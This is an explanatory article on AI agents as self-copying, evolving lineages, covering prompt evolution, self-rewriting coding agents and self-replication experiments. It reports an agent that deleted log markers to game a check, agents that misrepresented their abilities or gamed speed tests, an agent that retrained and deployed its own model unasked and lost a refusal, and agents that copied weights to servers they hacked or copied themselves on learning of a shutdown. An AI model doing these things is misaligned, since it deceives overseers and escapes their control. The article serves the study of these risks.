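Multiplication requires a second copy that can change separately. AgentFactory makes this possible by exporting helpers to other systems. In a demonstration, an agent in Claude Code used two helpers made in AgentFactory, one that transcribed audio and one that created spreadsheets. The agent ran both without modifying them, so the demonstration showed that helpers can spread but not that they diverge afterwards.

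### Three generations of a link checker

In a hypothetical lineage of saved subagents, a developer asks Claude for a subagent that finds broken links in a project's documentation. During its first run, one website blocks the subagent for sending requests too quickly, which it reports. Claude later copies the subagent's file for a second project and adds a rule to wait between requests. For a third project, Claude copies the second file but drops the rule, because few of the links there lead to outside websites. The first two files stay where they are.

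| Generation | Inherited text | Changed or new text | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "Check every link in the docs folder. List the broken ones." | Nothing |
| 2 | "Check every link in the ... folder. List the broken ones." | "docs" becomes "site"; "Wait two seconds between requests." | The record of the first run, apart from the lesson about waiting |
| 3 | "Check every link in the ... folder. List the broken ones." | "site" becomes "manual"; "Suggest a replacement for each." | "Wait two seconds between requests." |

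The request for a list passes through all three generations. The waiting rule is directed variation, and it comes from what happened to the first subagent while it was working. The loss of the rule is also heritable, because a copy of the third file would also lack it and could get blocked as the first subagent was. If Claude or the developer copies one version more often than the others because it works better, Lewontin's three conditions hold.

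However, similar wording alone would not show that one file descended from another. Claude might write almost the same file twice without looking at the first, because the same weights produced both. One could test for inheritance by putting an unusual instruction in the parent file and checking whether it reappears in the supposed copies.

### Which cases count as reproduction?

| Case | Verdict |
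|---|---|
| Ready-made subagent that cannot start others | A sterile offspring at most. Its parent contributes little beyond the task. |
| Fork that returns a result and ends | A closer copy of its parent and a better case of reproduction, but still no lasting lineage. |
| Subagents that start subagents | Scaffolded reproduction for a few generations. Depth limits and the end of the task leave selection little to work on. |
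| Saved subagent, skill or set of notes that an agent edits in place | Change in one continuing individual. |
| Saved subagent or skill that agents copy, change and copy again | Scaffolded reproduction of the file. The lineage can evolve if the changes affect how often agents copy it. |

The last conclusion relies on Godfrey-Smith's permissive account. Hintze's rule is stricter. It excludes cases where the environment determines what the offspring will be, and here the main agent, which is part of the file's environment, decides what each new file contains. The more of the old file the agent keeps, the stronger the case for calling it the new file's parent. If the agent keeps almost nothing, the new file is an artifact of the agent.

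## What happens when language models rewrite their own instructions?

Since 2022, researchers have evolved populations of programs and prompts using a language model to write each new version, much as an agent might copy and change saved subagents. Their experiments test how good a language model is as a source of variation. But they also show that the model's rewriting can push a whole population in one direction even without selection.

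### A language model as mutation operator

Avida's mutations were random. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) proposed having a language model write the mutations instead. The model learned from changes that programmers made to code on GitHub. Each example contained a file, the programmer's short description of the change, and the change itself. Given a new file and a description as vague as "small change", the model writes an edit that a programmer could plausibly have made.

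The team tested this on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, consisting of four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. A mutation succeeded only if it fixed every bug in one step. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs increased, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model, with only 300 million weights, could fix all five at once. This supports the idea that a language model could cross some fitness valleys in one step, at least where the better version resembles code that people write.

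The same approach works on prompts. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, started with prompts written by people, added some from a language model, and scored each on a set of sample questions. The program then chose two parents, giving prompt *i* with score *s<sub>i</sub>* this chance of selection:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s<sub>N</sub>*)

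GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, combined two parent prompts and altered the result. Once it had written *N* new prompts, the program kept the best *N* of the old and new ones. In a second version, GPT-3.5 found where two prompts differed and altered only those parts, on the theory that whatever good prompts share is probably useful.

The gains varied widely between tasks. With the second version, a small model's accuracy at recognising subjective sentences rose from 49.8% under a human-written prompt to 75.6%. On film reviews, it rose only from 88.8% to 90.2%. In both versions, the researchers supplied the instructions for combining and altering prompts, and these stayed the same throughout a run.

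### How Promptbreeder works

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) lets some of those instructions evolve too. The system has a population of 50 units. Each usually contains two *task prompts*, with instructions for approaching a question, and one *mutation prompt*, with instructions for rewriting a task prompt. The model works through a question with the first task prompt and uses the second to produce the final answer. Some units also include worked examples.

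Two formulas describe the central idea, where + means joining two texts:

- P′ = LLM(M + P). The model reads the mutation prompt M followed by the task prompt P, and writes a new task prompt P′.
- M′ = LLM(H + M). The model reads a fixed instruction H followed by the mutation prompt M, and writes a new mutation prompt M′.

H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". To create the first units, the program joins a description of the problem to a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the model turns these into task prompts. Evolution then proceeds in cycles:

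1. The program draws two units at random and scores each on 100 random training questions.
2. It copies the unit with the higher score.
3. It picks a mutation operator at random and applies it to the copy. In the simplest case, the model uses M to turn P into P′. In another, it first uses H to turn M into M′, and then uses M′ to rewrite P.
4. With a 10% chance, it replaces a task prompt in the copy with one from another unit, favouring units with high scores.
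5. It overwrites the losing unit with the altered copy. The winner stays in the population unchanged.

A generation consists of 25 such contests, and runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations. The operators fall into five classes:

| Class | Where the new text comes from |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model rewrites a task prompt as its mutation prompt directs, or writes a new one from the problem description alone. |
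| Estimation of distribution | The model continues a list of prompts from the current population, or of earlier prompts in the lineage that were once the best in the population. |
| Hypermutation | The model rewrites or replaces the mutation prompt, then applies the new one to the task prompt. |
| Lamarckian mutation | The model reads working that led to correct answers and infers an instruction that could have produced it. |
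| Crossover and shuffling | The program brings in a task prompt from another unit or changes the worked examples. |

"Lamarckian" refers to the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Here, what a unit produces while answering questions can change the text its descendants inherit.

### What the prompts evolved into

The prompts Promptbreeder evolved were often strange. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the best task prompt without worked examples was the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark. Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 83.9% with it, compared with 80.2% for "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", a prompt from another automatic method. Promptbreeder had the highest score without worked examples on seven of eight sets of maths and common-sense questions. On a hate-speech task it reached 89%, compared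 with 80% for a one-sentence prompt written by a person. Current models solve most such maths problems without special prompting, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

When units did carry worked examples, the task prompts often drifted into nonsense. On one set of word problems, the first task prompt had become a pair of dates after 2,400 mutations. Fernando and colleagues explain that performance in these runs depended mostly on the examples. With little selection on the task prompts, nonsensical changes could accumulate.

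The team also removed parts of the system one at a time in smaller runs with 10 units. Removing a self-referential part nearly always lowered fitness, but fitness fell most when the system started with the plain problem description instead of varied rewordings of it. In a separate test on hate speech, the researchers described the task only as "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%, compared with 64.6% when Lamarckian mutation was removed. When the description is this vague, correct working may be the best available clue to the task.

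Mutations helped far more often than in Avida. On GSM8K, a unit scored higher than its parent after 12% of direct mutations and 42% of hypermutations that created a new mutation prompt from scratch. But some of these improvements must have been luck, because a prompt whose true accuracy is 80% will typically score about four points too high or too low on 100 random questions.

The evidence that Promptbreeder found better ways to rewrite prompts is weaker than the evidence that it found better prompts. The most successful mutation prompt in the GSM8K run, which improved a task prompt 24% of the time, differs from H by one letter. Four of the six mutation prompts listed as most successful nearly repeat text that the researchers had supplied.

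### What "self-referential" means here

Fernando and colleagues call Promptbreeder *self-referential* because the model's output affects how it produces later output. A task prompt in generation 20 depends on mutation prompts that the model rewrote in earlier generations. EvoPrompt, by contrast, used the same rule for producing variation in every generation.

Most of the system stays fixed, however. The model's weights never change, and neither do H, the list of operators or the tournament. People also choose the training questions and the score, a limit Fernando and colleagues acknowledge, so Promptbreeder devises new ways of making variants but not of judging them. The system also can't edit the program that runs it, unlike agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

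Promptbreeder doesn't score mutation prompts directly. A mutation prompt survives only if the task prompts in its unit win their contests. Selection could therefore favour mutation prompts that make small changes because they help in the short term, as selection in Avida favoured low mutation rates.

This is a clear breeder scenario because, as with the bus timetables, an outside program does the copying and people set the criteria. Unlike in the timetable case, part of the mutation operator is heritable.

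### Learning from failed attempts

In Promptbreeder, direct mutation gives the model no information about why a prompt failed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) bases every mutation on that information. It picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a few tasks. A model then reads the prompt, the record of each attempt, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message, and proposes a revision. If the revision does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger set.

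One prompt began as a single-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the documents already found. It evolved into a page of advice, part of which was to search for what the first documents left out. For example, if those documents gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

GEPA also selects prompts differently, keeping each one that has the best score on at least one task, unless another prompt is at least as good on every task and better on some. It picks parents from these at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. On four sets of tasks, this raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, from 48.8 to 61.3. Always revising the prompt with the best overall score raised it only to 54.9, because the search kept trying to improve one prompt and got stuck.

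Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score across six sets of tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 trial runs per set. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per set, although it did better than GEPA on competition maths. Changing inherited text therefore sometimes improves a system more than changing its weights does, with far fewer trials.

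A lineage of prompts can also continue after its developers replace the underlying model. Prompts that evolved on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0 without further changes.

GEPA has richer directed variation than Promptbreeder, but its instruction for revising prompts doesn't evolve. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) instead trained the mutation operator. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to rewrite plain-language descriptions of how a program should behave, with low, medium or high mutation strength. The model also translates the descriptions into runnable programs. The strength setting changed which kinds of edits the model made. For small and moderate changes in behaviour, rewriting the description preserved more of the parent's fitness than changing the program itself.

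An agent can also revise its own prompt without any population. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own system prompts after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Like editing a helper in place, rewriting one's own prompt is not reproduction.

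### Change without selection

Suppose a prompt tells an agent to give away 40% of its money, and each rewrite raises the figure by three points on average. After ten rewrites the figure will be around 70%, even if generosity has no effect on which prompts survive. This is *mutation bias*, a tendency for mutation to produce some changes more often than others. Drift would raise the figure in some populations and lower it in others, whereas mutation bias pushes it the same way in all of them, which makes it easy to mistake for adaptation.

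Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for such biases in ordinary texts. A model received a text written by a person and rephrased it, continued it or took inspiration from it. Another instance of the model then did the same to the result, for 50 generations. To find out how far the starting text still mattered at the end, the researchers fitted a straight line to properties such as toxicity and length:

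final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

Differences between the starting texts survive if *s* is close to 1, but if it is close to 0, every chain ends near the same value, which the researchers call an attractor. For example, with *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.25, a text that starts at 0 ends at 0.3, one that starts at 1 ends at 0.55, and one that starts at 0.4 stays there. Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction for toxicity than for length. Attraction was also stronger with open-ended instructions than with restrictive ones, presumably because they leave more of the result to the model.

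The same problem is starker in programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. They ran 150 of these chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. They also recorded each program's skeleton, which is its structure without details such as "left" or "right", to separate structural changes from small substitutions.

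The language model made sensible changes, but it kept returning to the same few designs. In 87% of the chains, it produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps. The median was about 10, while random mutation from the same starting programs produced about 143. One chain alternated between two programs for most of its length.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Chains told to make "exploratory modifications" averaged 140 skeletons, about as many as under random mutation, while those told to make "a small mutation" averaged 1.7. Results also varied by model. In single runs, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 225. Gurkan and colleagues used one small programming language and only four wordings per model, so the ranking of models is uncertain. They also left open whether selection would stop a lineage from repeating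 the same few skeletons.

Promptbreeder describes a workaround for a bias of this kind. A model asked to continue a list of prompts ordered from worst to best wrote near-copies of the last entry. Falsely telling the model that the list ran from best to worst appeared to make the new prompts more varied.

### Did cooperation evolve among language models?

Mutation bias makes one of the best-known experiments on evolving agents hard to interpret. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which giving helps the group but leaves the giver with less. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Donors see how much the recipient gave in the previous round, and a little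 about how the recipient's earlier partner behaved. No pair meets twice, so an agent can benefit from generosity only through its reputation.

After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into a strategy of their own, so a new agent can inherit from as many as six parents. This continues for ten generations. The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

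Average wealth, which measures cooperation in this game, rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Claude's success depended on how much its first generation gave away. Those agents gave an average of 50% or more in the three runs that developed cooperation, but only 44% and 47% in the two that failed. The strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40%, while a tenth-generation agent opened by giving 62% and had detailed rules for giving less to stingy partners.

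Selection could explain the rise in cooperation if generous agents prospered because others rewarded them. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. The same was true in two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But Vallinder and Hughes also raise the possibility of mutation bias, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Such a bias could have raised cooperation among Claude agents and lowered it among GPT-4o agents even if survivors had been chosen at random.

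The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment cannot determine how much each contributed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest comparing the strategies of new agents while the rest of the population stays fixed. Another control would be to choose the survivors at random. Pilgrim and colleagues did this in their simulated market, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without selection, though the change was not statistically significant. If bias explains most of the difference between Claude and GPT-4o, it would come from the models' weights, and therefore from the developers who trained them.

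## How do agents that rewrite their own code form lineages?

The prompts in Promptbreeder evolved inside a program they could not change. A coding agent, however, can edit its own scaffold, which is mostly code. If it edits a copy and keeps the original, the result is a second agent that differs from the first and may be able to do the same.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Practical AI agents cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

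Their system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It then builds up an *archive* of agents over 80 rounds:

1. **Choosing a parent.** A program draws an agent from the archive at random. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. **Proposing a change.** The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test problems and proposes a new feature.
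3. **Editing the code.** The parent receives its proposal as an ordinary programming task and adds the feature to its own code. The edited version is the child.
4. **Testing the child.** On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. **Keeping the child.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The program discards all others.

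The last step is in effect a fertility test, since an agent that cannot edit code cannot have children. The parent stays in the archive, so its lineage can branch, unlike the README helper's. Lewontin's three conditions hold: the agents differ in their code, children inherit most of their parent's code, and agents with higher scores tend to have more children, though only because the selection program selects them as parents more often.

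The first agent's editing tool could only show or replace whole files. The system evolved a tool that could show particular lines and replace a single piece of text. It also evolved a workflow in which the agent makes several attempts at a problem and another model picks the best.

The share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the run. Some of the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% is probably luck, because the top scorer among many agents is likely to be one that happened to do well on those 50 problems.

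At two points in the SWE-bench run, a child scored below its parent but later had descendants that outscored all their predecessors. Some Avida lineages likewise acquired a harmful mutation just before they evolved EQU.

### What self-modification and the archive contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with each of its two main features removed in turn. In one version, the original agent made every edit, so improved agents never worked on their own successors. Scores rose early and then levelled off. This suggests that the improved agents were better at editing agents as well as at solving the test problems.

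The other version had no archive and always edited the newest agent that still worked. A bad edit then made later improvements harder, and the final agent was worse than the full system's. This version also removed selection by score, so the comparison shows that editing without selection does worse, but not whether keeping weaker agents is better than always editing the best one.

In a smaller experiment, the team tried to evolve agents that would stop claiming to have used tools when they had not. The check relied on markers that an agent's code wrote to a log whenever it used a tool. One agent removed the markers, which improved its score without solving the problem. GenProg had evolved a similar trick, deleting the files of correct answers, but here a language model wrote the edit. More search doesn't fix a faulty check, and in the mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*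 (Lo and Zhao, 2026), it only makes agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents with high scores will also have good descendants, but an agent might gain a few points by adding special cases that make its code harder to improve.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judged each agent by its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

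clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade

Suppose agents A and B have each attempted 20 tests, and so have their children:

| | Agent's own tests | Children's tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Agent B | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 24 of 40, or 60% |

Agent A has a higher score of its own, but B has a higher clade score because its children have done better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine then chooses a parent partly at random, with agents from better clades more likely to be chosen. It decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing.

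The clade score predicted an agent's long-term potential much better than the measures that earlier systems used. Its correlation with later improvement was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, while theirs ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. The best agent found on SWE-bench by searching with the clade score reached 56.7%, slightly above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% in the same comparison, but the Darwin Gödel Machine used 2.38 times as much computing time.

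Under a clade score, an agent whose descendants perform well gets more children, even if its own score was mediocre. This partly corrects selection's bias toward short-term success, which favoured low mutation rates in Avida.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a way for agents to learn from other branches of the family tree. An agent that failed a problem can read the record of an attempt at the same problem by an agent from another branch, and adapt what worked to its own code. This is closer to learning from a neighbour than to having two parents, because no code passes between the agents. The system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights.

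### AIDE²: improved agents with an outside editor

Weco AI's AIDE² evolves research agents, which improve code by trying changes and measuring the results. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrites the best research agent found so far. The new agent then works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, so it cannot win by using more resources. A program grades the new agent's solutions on data that the agent never sees, and it replaces the previous best only if its grade is higher.

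In eight days, the editor proposed 99 rewrites and the program accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. In two more runs, the program accepted two and four rewrites.

The lineage advanced unevenly. The candidate accepted at step 6 had 22 children before one of them beat it, while the one accepted at step 39 had eight. Rejected children had no descendants because the editor worked only on the current best candidate.

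Throughout this run, however, the engineers' agent did all the editing. The candidates inherited improvements but did not edit themselves, so in this respect AIDE² is closer to the bus timetable program than the Darwin Gödel Machine is. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an evolved agent would make a better editor. In three runs the editor was the candidate accepted at step 47, and in three others it was the engineers' agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, which the team considers inconclusive. Their experiments show that an agent can accumulate inherited improvements, but not that it becomes better at producing successors.

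Inherited code can also include changes that do nothing. The final agent had a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. The rule never changed the agent's choice in the outside tests, because it left the candidates in the same order. It may have survived by *hitchhiking*, the biological term for a useless trait spreading because it is inherited along with a useful one.

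The final agent cheated less than the first, even though the grade did not measure cheating. On a separate set of tasks, the agents wrote code for graphics chips and could see only how fast it ran in isolation. The researchers then checked whether the speed gains remained when the code ran inside larger training programs. By their measure, the first agent gamed the speed test in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

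The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair protected the agent's grade, so selection could have favoured making such repairs without favouring honesty.

### A repository with a recorded parent

These systems use family trees to search for better agents. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) instead describes OurArk, a system meant for building a personal agent that someone can own for years and use as the parent of others. OurArk divides an agent into three parts. The *body* is a repository, a versioned folder that holds the agent's code, prompts, skills and tests. The *state* is its memories, passwords and logs. The *reasoner* is a language model that the agent calls as an outside service.

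A program called Genesis creates a descendant once the user has chosen a parent, a name and a mission:

1. It checks that the parent's repository has no unsaved changes and records its exact version.
2. It copies the files that make up the parent's body and replaces names and other identifying text.
3. It writes the child's name, mission and generation into the copy, along with the identity of its parent.
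4. It sets up a separate repository for the child.
5. It installs the other software that the child needs and runs the tests inherited from the parent. If any test fails, it rejects the child.
6. It saves the child's first version and records that version's identifier.

Genesis copies the parent's files as text and then runs them as a program, the same two ways that von Neumann's machine used its tape. The child doesn't receive the parent's memories, so a lesson from experience can pass to it only if someone has written it into the body.

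The prototype has produced a line of four agents. Lucy had only basic abilities, Adam could adopt changes from its parent and learn from other agents, Seth could handle scheduled tasks, and Enoch could propose and test changes to its own body. A person must approve each change before Enoch adopts it. Enoch can also look at later changes to its parent and adapt them, although Zhao and Zhao have not tested this process from start to finish. Animals, by contrast, cannot take new genes from a parent after birth.

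Zhao and Zhao hold that the body, a repository, carries the agent's identity. An owner can keep, inspect and move the repository, and it persists when the owner switches to another model. Their tests, most of which used simulated services, show that Genesis can create working descendants over two successive generations. None measured whether an agent behaves the same after a change of model, so their view is a decision about what to count as the agent. The lineage had no siblings, so it provides no evidence of selection.

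### An agent that replaced its own model

OurArk assumes that the owner chooses the model. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the security company Irregular, described experiments in which an agent changed the model without being told to. Irregular used one open-weight model both to run a coding agent and to power an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain English into an invented query language, but at first it got none of the held-out test queries right.

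Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent identified the shared model as the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The application and every later instance of the agent then ran on the new model.

The agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a model. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application itself had a clear fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement.

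Fine-tuning changed more than the translations. In Irregular's experiments, an updated model could reproduce sensitive information from its training data without access to the source, and self-modification removed a refusal that the earlier model had learned. Every agent and service that used the model inherited such changes, regardless of its own code.

### What carries identity?

Gorbachev, in *Compound Agents Agenda*, argues that most of an agent's capabilities lie in its weights, but that it is far from clear what counts as the agent's "self". The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments make it possible to separate the two influences, because Zhang and colleagues ran the original and evolved code on different models. These are the shares of SWE-bench problems solved:

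| Model | Original code | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The evolved code helped with all three models, so its advantage does not depend on one set of weights. But it added 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 with o3-mini, which went from the best of the three with the original code to the worst with the evolved code. An agent's ability therefore depends on both its code and its model. Similarly, Spiegelman's RNA mutant had an advantage over the original only when a certain chemical was present.

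When people keep the code but swap the models, the code forms the lineage and the model is part of its environment. In Irregular's case, the agent fine-tuned the old weights to produce a new version and deployed it, so the weights form a separate lineage. One agent can therefore belong to two lineages, inheriting a search method through its scaffold code and a learned refusal through its weights.

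This separation is less clean if a model also writes the code. A model that keeps returning to the same few designs, as the one in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment did, could make a code lineage look more consistent than inheritance alone would. The tests in the table don't settle this, because they changed the model that solved the problems, not the one that edited the code. A better test would be to continue the same lineage with a different model editing the code and see which features survive.

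### What people keep fixed

None of these systems leaves everything open to change:

| System | What can change | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' tools, prompts and workflow | The models, the test problems, the archive and the rule for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agents' code | The model, the test problems, the computing budget and the rules for choosing which agents to edit and test |
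| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agents' code | The model, the test problems, the types of edit and the rules for choosing among them |
| AIDE² | The candidates' code, including how they search and manage their context | Both models, the editor in the main run, the tasks, the budgets and the rule that keeps the highest grade |
| OurArk | The repository, including the code that handles changes to it | The owner chooses the parent, name, mission and model, and approves changes |
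| Irregular's experiment | The application and the shared model's weights | The goal, and the agent's tools and access |

Some newer systems keep fewer of their parts fixed. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes HyperAgents, which puts the agent that solves tasks and the agent that modifies it into one editable program, so the procedure for making changes can itself change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer that provides early feedback evolves along with the coding agents. But people still supply the benchmark for the coding agents, and researchers dispute whether that makes the process a kind of breeding.

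In Irregular's experiment, the agent trained a replacement model and put it into service because that was one way to do the job and its existing permissions allowed it. The experiment had no archive and no rule for choosing parents.

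## Can AI agents copy their own weights and keep the copies running?

Irregular's agent replaced the old model with a retrained one, so the number of models stayed the same. A model multiplies only if a second copy is started while the first is still running. Since 2024, researchers have shown that agents running on several open-weight models can do this on request, and that the copies can make further copies. The tests ended soon after the copies started, so they provide little evidence about how long a copy could keep running.

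### What copying requires

To copy itself, an agent needs access to its weights and a second machine with enough memory to run them. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for example, takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs powerful graphics processors. To keep running, the copy needs continued use of that machine, so someone has to pay for it or at least leave it on.

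A weight file does nothing until a program runs it. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) therefore count a copy only if both the model and its scaffold are running on the target machine. The copy must also be able to do whatever the original does and keep working if the original stops.

An agent on a closed model usually can't meet this standard, because it exchanges text with a company's server and the weights stay there. The agent can copy its scaffold, but the copy will send its requests to the same server, and both agents will stop if the company turns that server off. To become independent, the agent would have to get the weights off the company's computers. An agent on an open-weight model often runs on the same machine as its weights, and anyone can download another set. Hintze notes that the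 model still cannot read its own weights. It copies them as a person would, by running a command to copy the file.

### The first complete copies

Researchers first tested parts of the problem separately. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for abilities that include acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later tested their own models on related tasks, such as installing a small open-weight model on another machine, and concluded that the models could do few of the important tasks.

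A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication. Its first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), covered two open-weight models. Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90%, sometimes after more than 30 steps of planning and action.

In their 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues tested 32 models with ten trials each. They told each agent to replicate itself and gave it login details for requesting a new virtual machine. They supplied no list of steps and deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements. A trial succeeded if the new model and its scaffold were running and the new agent answered a greeting.

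Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Two models had the highest success rate, 70%, and a 14-billion-weight model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in 30% of its trials. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.69). But each rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten trials, and seven successes would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 40% and 90%.

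The definition also requires that a copy be able to make another, but the greeting showed only that the copy was running. Pan and colleagues reset the machines after every trial, so no second generation could arise.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, went back to testing skills separately: obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so an agent that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would score above 50%. An agent that has to do everything in sequence needs to be much more reliable, because one failure can end the attempt.

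All these tests measure whether an agent can copy itself when asked, but it is less clear whether it would do so unasked. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which an agent working on something else learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to. But according to Air and colleagues, the UK institute observed no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

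### Copies that made further copies

Unlike the Fudan tests, those by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research required the agents to gain access to the target machine themselves, and required some of the copies to repeat the process. The team built the target servers for the experiment and counted a run as successful if the new copy of the model answered requests.

| Model in charge | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
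|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0 (0%) |
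| GPT-5.1 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all its runs. When it tried, it often failed to start the subagent that was supposed to do the copying, which was needed because one context could not hold the whole job. The main agent gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started the subagent in only 15.

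The closed models had the highest success rate, but they did not reproduce themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 started copies of an Alibaba model because it could not access its own weights. Godfrey-Smith's third criterion requires offspring to be broadly of the same kind as their parent, and these copies were much less capable than Opus 4.6. In a lineage that began with Opus 4.6, the first round of copying would succeed 81% of the time, but later rounds would depend on the Alibaba model, which had a 19% success rate on the same task.

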